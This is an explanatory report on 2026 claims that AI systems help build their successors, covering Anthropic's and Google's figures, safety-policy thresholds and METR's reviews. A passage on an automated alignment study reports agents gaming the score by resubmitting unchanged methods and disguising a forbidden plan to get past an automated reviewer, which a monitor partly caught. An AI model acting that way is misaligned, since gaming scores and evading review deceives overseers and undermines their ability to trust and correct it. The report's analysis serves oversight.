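# Claims that AI systems train themselves and that developers conceal it: evidence, disclosure and incentives

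## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. In the strict sense, no human researcher takes part. In the classic version of the idea, from 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself. That machine could do the same, and Good expected runaway growth in machine intelligence that would leave human intelligence far behind.

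The idea that AI could train itself was a thought experiment for sixty years. In 2026 executives of the leading AI companies began to say that this was happening, at least in part, at their own companies. They were referring to AI research and development (AI R&D), which includes the ideas, code, data, training runs, experiments and evaluation that go into making an AI system. Some critics think the companies exaggerate how much of this work their models do, while others suspect the models do more than the companies admit. Both criticisms are hard to assess because "AI is training itself" can mean at least four different things.

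### Four meanings of "training itself"

Developers routinely use models to help train other models, and companies have published on the practice for years. One model writes sample answers or practice problems, or it grades the answers of a model in training, and the training program then shifts the second model towards answers with higher grades. In 2022 Anthropic described one such method, constitutional AI, in which the grading model compares answers against written principles. People choose the principles and the grader, and they start and stop the run.

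Developers also routinely use models to write code. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have "for years" used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Los Angeles Times). On that view, a kind of recursive self-improvement (RSI) has been under way for a while. Thickstun said that experiments in which models train and improve new AI systems had so far brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, thinks AI companies are now much closer to those leaps.

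Research under human direction is newer. A person gives the model a question, and the model plans the steps, runs the experiments and returns a result. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic reported in the same month that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision. Both companies assessed their own systems. Few people doubt that models now do such work, but people disagree about how much of it models do, how good it is and how much correction it needs.

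A model that designs and trains its successor on its own would be recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the strict sense, and nobody has shown one. The evidence would have to come from the records of a complete development run, which would need to show who chose the goal, data and architecture, diagnosed the failures, allocated the chips and decided that the result was good enough. Even if a model did all of this, the successor would still have to beat its predecessor on tests that neither of them designed, and then produce a better successor of its own, because a single round is only automation. An agent that trains a small model in a short experiment is far from meeting this standard, even if the experiment is useful.

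### What executives have said

Elon Musk made the strongest claim early, in March 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times article, he said of the Grok models made by his company xAI that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" and that "every successive model is built by the one before it". He added that the process was not yet fully automated, but that it might be by the end of the year and would be no later than 2027. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was beginning across the industry, and gave this as a reason to slow down.

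On 14 October Google published a video of a roundtable on Gemini 4 Argon, its new flagship model, in which the co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". The English wording comes from *2027*, a personal blog post by The Random Archivist. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, has the same phrase in translation in *谷歌布林重磅发声*, its summary of Business Insider's report. Brin gave the smaller Flash models that Google had released before Argon as an example, and described researchers and models working together on the next version.

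Two weeks later, on Alphabet's earnings call of 28 October, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors, "I would expect the next twelve months to see continued acceleration because of RSI" (Search Engine Journal, *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). He had been more guarded earlier that month in a podcast interview with Kantrowitz, *Sundar Pichai*. Asked about Brin's remark, he answered that "we are pretty far from the end state of RSI" and that Google had "RSI loops along with AI researchers" in various parts of model development. Pichai's words describe research under human direction, and on a fair reading Brin's do too. Only Musk's line about each model building the next sounds like the strict sense, and Musk himself withdrew that reading.

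The companies can all use the term because they mean different things by it. The Los Angeles Times article notes that some apply it to any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that pursues that goal with full autonomy. Pichai speaks of a continuum. OpenAI describes "full RSI" as a distant stage and concedes that it does not yet know how to get there safely. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a sceptical essay by the futurist Ramez Naam, finds the same spread in general usage, from tools that make human researchers more productive to AI that bootstraps itself.

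This ambiguity affects forecasts. The advisory firm Gladstone AI asked staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind when RSI would arrive. IT之家 reports their answer as RSI that may begin within three to twelve months, while *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports it as full RSI beginning in that period. These are different predictions, and the weaker one had already come true in Brin's loose sense of RSI. The problem is worse for legislation. In September, Ro Khanna, a member of the US House of Representatives, announced a bill to ban self-improving AI. If it used the broad definition, such a ban would cover the grading models and coding assistants that every developer uses, but if it used the strict one, it would cover nothing known to exist.

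### Code share, uplift and pace

Most published numbers measure one of three quantities. Code share is the fraction of a company's new code that models write. Uplift is how much more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. The pace of progress is how fast models improve. Researchers express a change in that pace as an acceleration factor, which is the present rate of capability progress divided by the rate in an earlier baseline period. Measuring the rate requires a common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' risk assessments, estimated an acceleration factor for Anthropic in November 2026.

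A high share of AI-written code does not necessarily mean much uplift. Models may write the easy lines while people write the hard ones, or they may write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, and someone has to check all of it. Nor does uplift among programmers translate directly into faster AI progress. On the October call, Pichai also reported that teams using Argon had shipped 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. Those teams work on Chrome, Ads and Search, so their output bears only indirectly on how fast Google builds the next Gemini.

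DeepMind's own safety report on Argon gives widely different figures for different measures of AI's role in its work. Models write more than 75% of the laboratory's working code, according to ixbt.com's summary of the report. But staff handed only 11.9% of code submissions entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April, and about 88% of changes still need human editing. People still choose the research directions, design the experiments and diagnose failed training runs. DeepMind also tracks Gemini's improvement with an index built on 92 tests. The index has risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, an acceleration factor of about 1.3, but the difference is not statistically significant. DeepMind concluded that it saw no significant end-to-end acceleration of its research. That judgement is not a strong measurement either, because it rests largely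 on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists.

A little arithmetic explains how so much automation can yield so little speed. Suppose that a project takes 100 days, and that a model makes 55 days' worth of the work twelve times faster. Those 55 days shrink to about 4.6. The other 45 days stay as they were, so the project now takes just under 50 days and runs about twice as fast. In general, if a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by the factor

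$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

With *f* = 0.55 and *s* = 12, the factor is 2.02. Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law and use it for programs that run partly in parallel. Even if the model did its share of the work instantly, the factor would rise only to 1/0.45, or 2.2. It can go higher only if the model takes on more kinds of work. With a share of 0.75 and the same twelvefold speed, the factor would be 3.2.

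DeepMind's 75% should not be used as *f* in the formula, because *f* is the share of total time that the automated work used to take. If writing code had taken a fifth of the total time and models now did three quarters of the writing, *f* would be 0.15. The whole process would then run about 1.16 times as fast, and noise in a benchmark index could easily hide a gain of that size.

All these inputs are invented for illustration, so the result is not an estimate for any company. The most serious omission is computing power. A researcher who can write an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for chips to run it on, and faster researchers make the queue longer. Pichai said in the interview, as Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* reports, that Google's present supply follows from decisions he made in 2024 and that "everyone is short". He sees some good in this, since scarcity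 pushes researchers towards more efficient algorithms. Computing power also makes AI's contribution harder to measure, because a company that buys more chips may improve its models faster without any help from AI. Argon scored above DeepMind's trend line, which DeepMind attributed to investment and computing power.

The formula also treats the work as a fixed list of tasks, done one after another and no harder than last year's. In practice, people spend time checking what models produce, and good ideas may become harder to find. The formula describes a single generation, whereas the argument for RSI is about how *f* and *s* change from one generation to the next. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His figure depends on his model of diminishing returns, and he says he could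 be wrong.

### Five forms of concealment

People who suspect companies of hiding something are right that developers use models for their own work, whether or not they ever release them. This practice is known as internal deployment. Brin said openly that Google would be a couple of models ahead by the time the public saw his video, and Jawa Pos' *Sergey Brin Sebut AI Google Memasuki Fase Perbaikan Diri* (2026) relays a Business Insider report that Google employees were already testing a model called Carbon. The Random Archivist also suspects that important parts of the self-improvement loop already run inside the laboratories "out of public view". That may be so, but the existence of an unreleased model does not prove it. The charge of concealment covers at least five kinds of conduct, and each needs its own evidence.

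The most serious form of concealment is a false statement. To establish one, a critic needs the public statement, an internal record from the same period that contradicts it, and some sign that the speaker knew of the record. The statement also has to be definite enough to be false. "We have not achieved RSI" is hardly definite enough until the company says what it means by recursive self-improvement (RSI).

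Withholding is more common and harder to judge, since every company keeps trade secrets. The evidence has to show that the company had the information and that someone outside the company was entitled to it under a law, a contract or the company's own promise. Redaction, the removal of non-public information from a report before publication at the developer's request, is a visible kind of withholding. Readers can assess it if they know how much was removed, what kind of information it was, and whether an outsider saw the full text.

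The most important dates for judging delay are when the company learned of something and when it told those concerned. A gap of several weeks may reflect an honest investigation. It looks worse if the company missed a deadline, or released a model or raised money in the meantime.

Selective reporting means publishing some true results and leaving out others, so that the whole misleads. A system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually at release, can mislead in this way even if every line is accurate. To prove it, one would need the full set of results, or at least a list of the tests that the company planned before it knew the outcomes. Google offers a mild test case. Pichai's phrase "continued acceleration because of RSI" implies that an acceleration was already under way, but his laboratory had just reported that it could not find a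 significant one. Investors who heard only the call got a rosier picture than readers of the safety report. But Google published that report, and Pichai may have meant the speed of coding and releases, so this looks like loose talk rather than concealment.

The last form depends on how a developer defines the thresholds in its safety policy, not on secrecy. Such a policy typically sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards or further action. Suppose one threshold is met only when a model can replace an entire research team. A company whose models do nine tenths of the research would then have nothing to report, and everything it published would be true. Outsiders can compare the test results with the dated versions of the policy to see whether the model would have crossed the original threshold. A change made shortly before a model reaches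 the threshold needs more explanation than one made years earlier.

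## Anthropic's published figures on Claude's share of its research

Much of what outsiders know about Claude's part in building new versions of Claude comes from *When AI builds itself*, an essay Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for Anthropic's in-house institute in June 2026. The essay states that Anthropic has not reached recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the strict sense, but uses previously unpublished internal data to argue that AI already speeds up the company's AI R&D. In September, Anthropic added an index of how much of this work Claude leads. Anthropic produced all of these numbers itself, and outsiders can check very few of them.

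### Code and output per engineer

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's working software in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly cited 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code, and The Decoder used that figure in its headline. Favaro and Clark consider 80% a cautious number because the software that traces lines to Claude misses some of them, and other automatic tools wrote part of the remaining code.

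People at Anthropic therefore no longer type most of the company's code. But the codebase also runs products such as the claude.ai website, and the essay gives no separate share for the code that trains models. So it does not follow that Claude builds itself, although the title of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* might suggest it.

The essay also reports that engineers now produce eight times as much code, but it gives two different baselines. The introduction compares current output with the average for 2021 to 2025, while the body compares the typical engineer's daily output in the second quarter of 2026 with the same measure in 2024. Output had already begun to climb in 2025, so a baseline that includes that year should give a smaller multiple. Favaro and Clark concede that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain",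 because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

The two code figures seem inconsistent. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now. If Claude wrote 80% of them, the remaining 160 still exceed the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Yet the essay quotes an employee who had written no code for about five months. The remainder most likely contains a lot of generated code and unattributed work by Claude. If so, a line of code in 2026 does not represent the same human effort as a line in 2024, and the ratio of the two line counts is a poor measure of productivity.

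Some of the new code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because the company would hardly have assigned anyone to the job for that long.

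Human review of all this code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so the company now has Claude read every proposed change first. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Many employees, though not all, think Claude's code is now about as good as their colleagues'. Outsiders could not verify any of this without access to Anthropic's code and the software that attributes its authorship.

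### What staff report and what Claude grades

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, compared with using no AI. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude the extra jobs that inflate the code figures. The median answer was about four times as much.

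The people who use the tool estimated this uplift themselves, and each had to imagine a month of work without it. Anthropic believes the true uplift was somewhat lower. It notes that many respondents may not have thought hard about the question, and it cites research by METR in which programmers overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's staff surveys in its May review of the company's February risk report, and recommended different framing, a bigger sample and finer answer options. The later and much higher estimate of about twelvefold rests on informal Slack polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

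People making such an estimate can easily leave out the time they spend managing the model. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic studied its own workforce and found that setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. The survey is good evidence that researchers find Claude very useful, but weak evidence for the figure of four.

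Favaro and Clark also report that Claude Code sessions on the most open-ended tasks succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months before. Another copy of Claude judges the sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A grader from the same model family may share the agent's blind spots and miss its mistakes. Anthropic also warns that the rate can swing in the short term because users choose which tasks to hand over, and the mix changes from month to month.

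Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, gave various models the work up to that point and prompted each for a next step. A separate Claude, which had access to how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, as better than the researcher's in 51% of cases and the one from Mythos Preview as better in 64%, a difference of about 17 cases.

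Anthropic picked moments when its researchers went wrong, so a win rate above half does not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. In a footnote, Anthropic reports that the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time on another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong. The test is useful for comparing successive models, and Anthropic presents it as an early signal. Nobody outside the company can repeat it without the private transcripts.

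### Experiments in which people set the goal

Anthropic gives every new model the same programming exercise. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

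This is better evidence than the survey, since the result is timed and every model starts from the same code. The size of the number means little, though, because, as Anthropic points out, it depends on how much the starting code can be improved and does not carry over to real training runs. Engineers have presumably already removed the easy waste from those runs. Anyone with the starting code and the checks could repeat the exercise on a released model.

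The essay's strongest example of research, as opposed to programming, is a project from April 2026 on a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make models behave as people intend. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score starts from how well the weak supervisor does alone (*W*) and ends at how well the strong model does after training on correct answers (*S*). If the strong model reaches performance *P* under weak supervision, the share of the gap that it recovers is

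$$\frac{P-W}{S-W}$$

For example, if *W* were 60 and *S* were 80, a result of 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the actual gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared their findings with each other.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents also had much more working time, since two people put in perhaps 80 hours in a normal week, a tenth of the agents' total. More seriously, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents may have found methods that suited the test setup better than the underlying problem. The project shows that Claude can run a long search for a better score, but not how often such a search finds something a developer can use.

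In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this more broadly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Kirchner worked at the company and Wen was at UC Berkeley. They selected ten known failures, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to reduce it in a small model whose weights anyone can download. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and submitted it to a separate evaluator. They could build on each other's results.

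Human researchers also chose how to score the methods. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and on each one the evaluator measured how much the new method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. If 1 is perfect, a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The evaluator then took the geometric mean of these results, which falls to zero if even one benchmark doesn't improve. It disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. On all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had not seen.

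For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers with AI safety experience to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average search of 6.4 hours. The comparison was lopsided, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts and so benefits from luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

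A second comparison bears more directly on what people still contribute. Thirty runs started from a human idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so human suggestions for a method added nothing measurable in this setting. The choice of score, however, mattered a great deal. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, their gains did not generalise, so whoever picked the benchmarks had already done an important part of the research.

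The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor, also built on Claude, flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), a count that excludes any cheating it missed. Most of the flagged agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance, and some had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result.

The part of the study closest to AI training AI tested whether Claude Sonnet 5 could improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not choose the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version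 had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Sonnet 5 carried out one stage of a stronger model's training towards a target that people set, which is much less than designing a successor.

Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, so other researchers can rerun the experiments on the small models, but only Anthropic can rerun the one on Opus 4.8. The results may not extend to research without a ready-made score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment work is vague and hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, even without trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues cite this argument and chose problems with benchmarks partly to avoid such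 errors.

### The R&D Automation Index

Experiments like these show what Claude can do under set conditions. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published on 17 September 2026, is an attempt to measure how much of the company's everyday AI R&D Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with full autonomy. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

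An incident from the June essay, which predates the index, can illustrate the levels. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting after another, found that a debugging option was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. That looks like AL4. At AL0, the engineer would have tracked down the cause alone. At AL3, the engineer would have decided what to test next and had Claude run each test. At AL5, Claude would have noticed the crashes, decided that they needed fixing and installed the fix without anyone asking.

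Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was rated AL3 or above, and Anthropic found no area at AL5. The company drew its evidence from internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and its own models did the rating. Thinking and conversation are harder to find in such records than written work, so the index may undercount what people do. In addition, 26% of tasks could be much less than 26% of the hours or of the value.

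The line between "collaborates" and "leads" is also blurry, and much of the work is just below it. If more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or higher and 26% is at AL4, at least 64% is at AL3. A slightly more generous rater who moved a tenth of that up one level would add more than six points to the index. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged both the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Still, the direction of the change is much more credible than the exact level, because a bias that stayed constant from month to month could not produce a rise from under 1% to 26%.

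Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the 26% figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, and a company could raise it without getting any faster, for instance by having AI do tasks that people would have finished just as quickly. Like DeepMind's 75% code share, the 26% cannot be used as *f* in the speed-up formula.

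Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. They were not equivalent to a staff of 30,000, since agents in the company's study of its workforce spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 out of a billion. Such a low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor is lenient. A second system reviews activity afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people.

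The third measurement was the share of computing power that went to safety work. In one week of July, this was about 6% for AI R&D overall and about 12% for AI-driven AI R&D. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative, but it decided which work counted as safety, and one week is a small sample.

Outsiders cannot recalculate these figures from public information. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor them, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the company has also promised to keep publishing the measurements. The August value of the index is still the latest known.

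### Disclosure on the company's own terms

These publications count against the simplest version of the concealment charge, that Anthropic hides how much of its research it has automated. A company trying to hide this would not announce that Claude leads a quarter of the work. Anthropic also published results that weaken its own case, such as the 20% win rate against good human decisions and the supervision method that did not transfer. Because the index is regular, critics can also see if Anthropic changes the method or stops publishing after a month of awkward results.

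The figures settle less about selective reporting. Anthropic chose the measures, the periods and the raters, and outsiders do not know which other measures it considered and left out. The most important omission from both publications was an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving because of AI. When outsiders examined that question, Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement of 5 November in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised that in the coming weeks the company would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress.

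The omission matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The figures in the June essay and the September index showed that Claude was doing more of the work each month, but readers could not have worked out from them how close Anthropic was to either threshold.

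## How Anthropic judged its own threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, first published in September 2023. Anthropic writes the policy, assesses its own models against it and decides whether it has crossed a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have the final say on each risk assessment. They then share the assessment with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to hold it to account.

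### The threshold and its consequences

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets two tests for automated research, and meeting either one crosses the threshold. The substitution test is met if Anthropic's models could replace its "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. The speed test requires "dramatic acceleration", meaning that Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That pace must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

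To meet the test, the doubling must also be plausibly "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", rather than to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. And the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal period, for a ninefold gain. A company moving at double the rate would achieve an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in the same time. Doubling researchers' output does not meet the test by itself.

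Anthropic planned that if it crossed the threshold, it would do ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, and test its models' alignment systematically. It also planned to get better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. Some of this work was under way before the company declared the threshold met in November. It had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal on breaking safeguards as completed on 6 October, after a comparison on its biological weapons filters.

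The firmest new duty is external review. If a risk report covers a model above the threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers can't judge the conclusion, at least one organisation with no financial interest in Anthropic must see a nearly complete version and publish its opinion.

Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop training or hold back a model. The company recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry, including a strong argument that no outsider, employee or model could use the technology to cause a catastrophe. It does not promise to meet that standard if other developers don't, but it aims to follow the recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will require a strong argument that it has contained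 the risk.

### How the policy changed

The first version was stricter on this point. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that part of this promise had lapsed, because Anthropic had defined the capabilities that would call for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

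In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). A model would cross the lower threshold if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

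Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) came into force without the entry-level threshold. The test was now whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". A skeptic could cite this as a clear case of a company removing a threshold just as its models approached it. In Anthropic's defence, crossing the entry-level threshold would mainly have obliged it to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. It had already promised to write such reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day of its determination.

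Version 3.0 also ended the pledge to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests could often show that a model was near a threshold but not whether it had crossed it, which weakened the public case for action. It also said that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that a single company might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place. It cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

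The argument about competitors has some force, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the change, answers that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, although people could easily get the impression that it had bound itself. The old pledge was therefore weaker than it sounded, which gives Anthropic some defence against the charge of breaking it but does not excuse overselling it.

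In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic clarified that the threshold concerned the speed of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. It also stated that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It described both changes as minor. In March, researchers had reported a fourfold productivity uplift in Anthropic's own staff survey, which would have met the threshold if it concerned productivity. The first change ruled out that reading, but version 3.0 had already referred to years of "AI progress", so the reading Anthropic kept was also the more natural one.

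### The February risk report and METR's objections

Anthropic published its first risk report under the new policy in February 2026. The section on automated research covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and was not very close to doing so. It examined AI research because it knows that field best, and treated it as an early proxy for other fields, such as weapons development. From this it concluded that the risk of a catastrophe through automated research was very low.

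The evidence was limited because Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule much out. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

METR assessed the argument in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, with access to the survey questions and other private material. It graded each problem as minor, significant or critical, reserving "critical" for problems that would make it reject a key conclusion, and found no critical ones. It rated the sample size a minor problem and the answer options a significant one. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have given the same answer as sixteen who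 saw a 1% chance. Only the second group's estimates would support a claim of very low risk. METR suggested adding an option below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

The survey's framing may also have nudged the answers downwards. It was called "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its opening line said that staff's answers would help rule ASL-4 in or out. The most important question came under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR rated this concern as minor.

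Even so, five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It noted that people may feel pressure to give the reassuring answer when an employer follows up only on the alarming ones.

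Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR classed this as a significant problem with the information in the report. It is the clearest error in the case, but a small one. The bigger omission is that almost a third of the sample had first given an answer that did not fit the conclusion, though Anthropic had disclosed this in the Opus 4.6 system card.

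METR's other significant objections were to Anthropic's reasoning. METR's own experiments had shown that programmers are bad at judging how AI affects their work, so it doubted that employees could estimate what a new model might do with better tools. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields without defending that assumption. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

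The most important objection was that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. Models might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction. The survey could not detect this because its question was whether a model could replace a person. That question came from the old entry-level threshold, whereas the one in force from 24 February was about speed. Anthropic did monitor the pace of improvement for signs of acceleration. It shared private data on this and on the model's mistakes, which made METR somewhat less worried.

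METR still accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of science. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the original report. The months of uneventful use are good evidence about the risk, but they came after the release, so Anthropic could not have considered them when it decided to release the model.

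METR expected Anthropic to respond by disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, as in the survey itself. METR wrote an updated review on that assumption, dropping one significant and one minor objection, but recommends that readers use the original. The corrections would make the description of the survey accurate but would not improve the survey itself. METR also asked for earlier signs of acceleration, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency and in spending on research. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review under the terms of the pilot, but it allowed publication without redactions.

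### Acceleration estimates in the system cards

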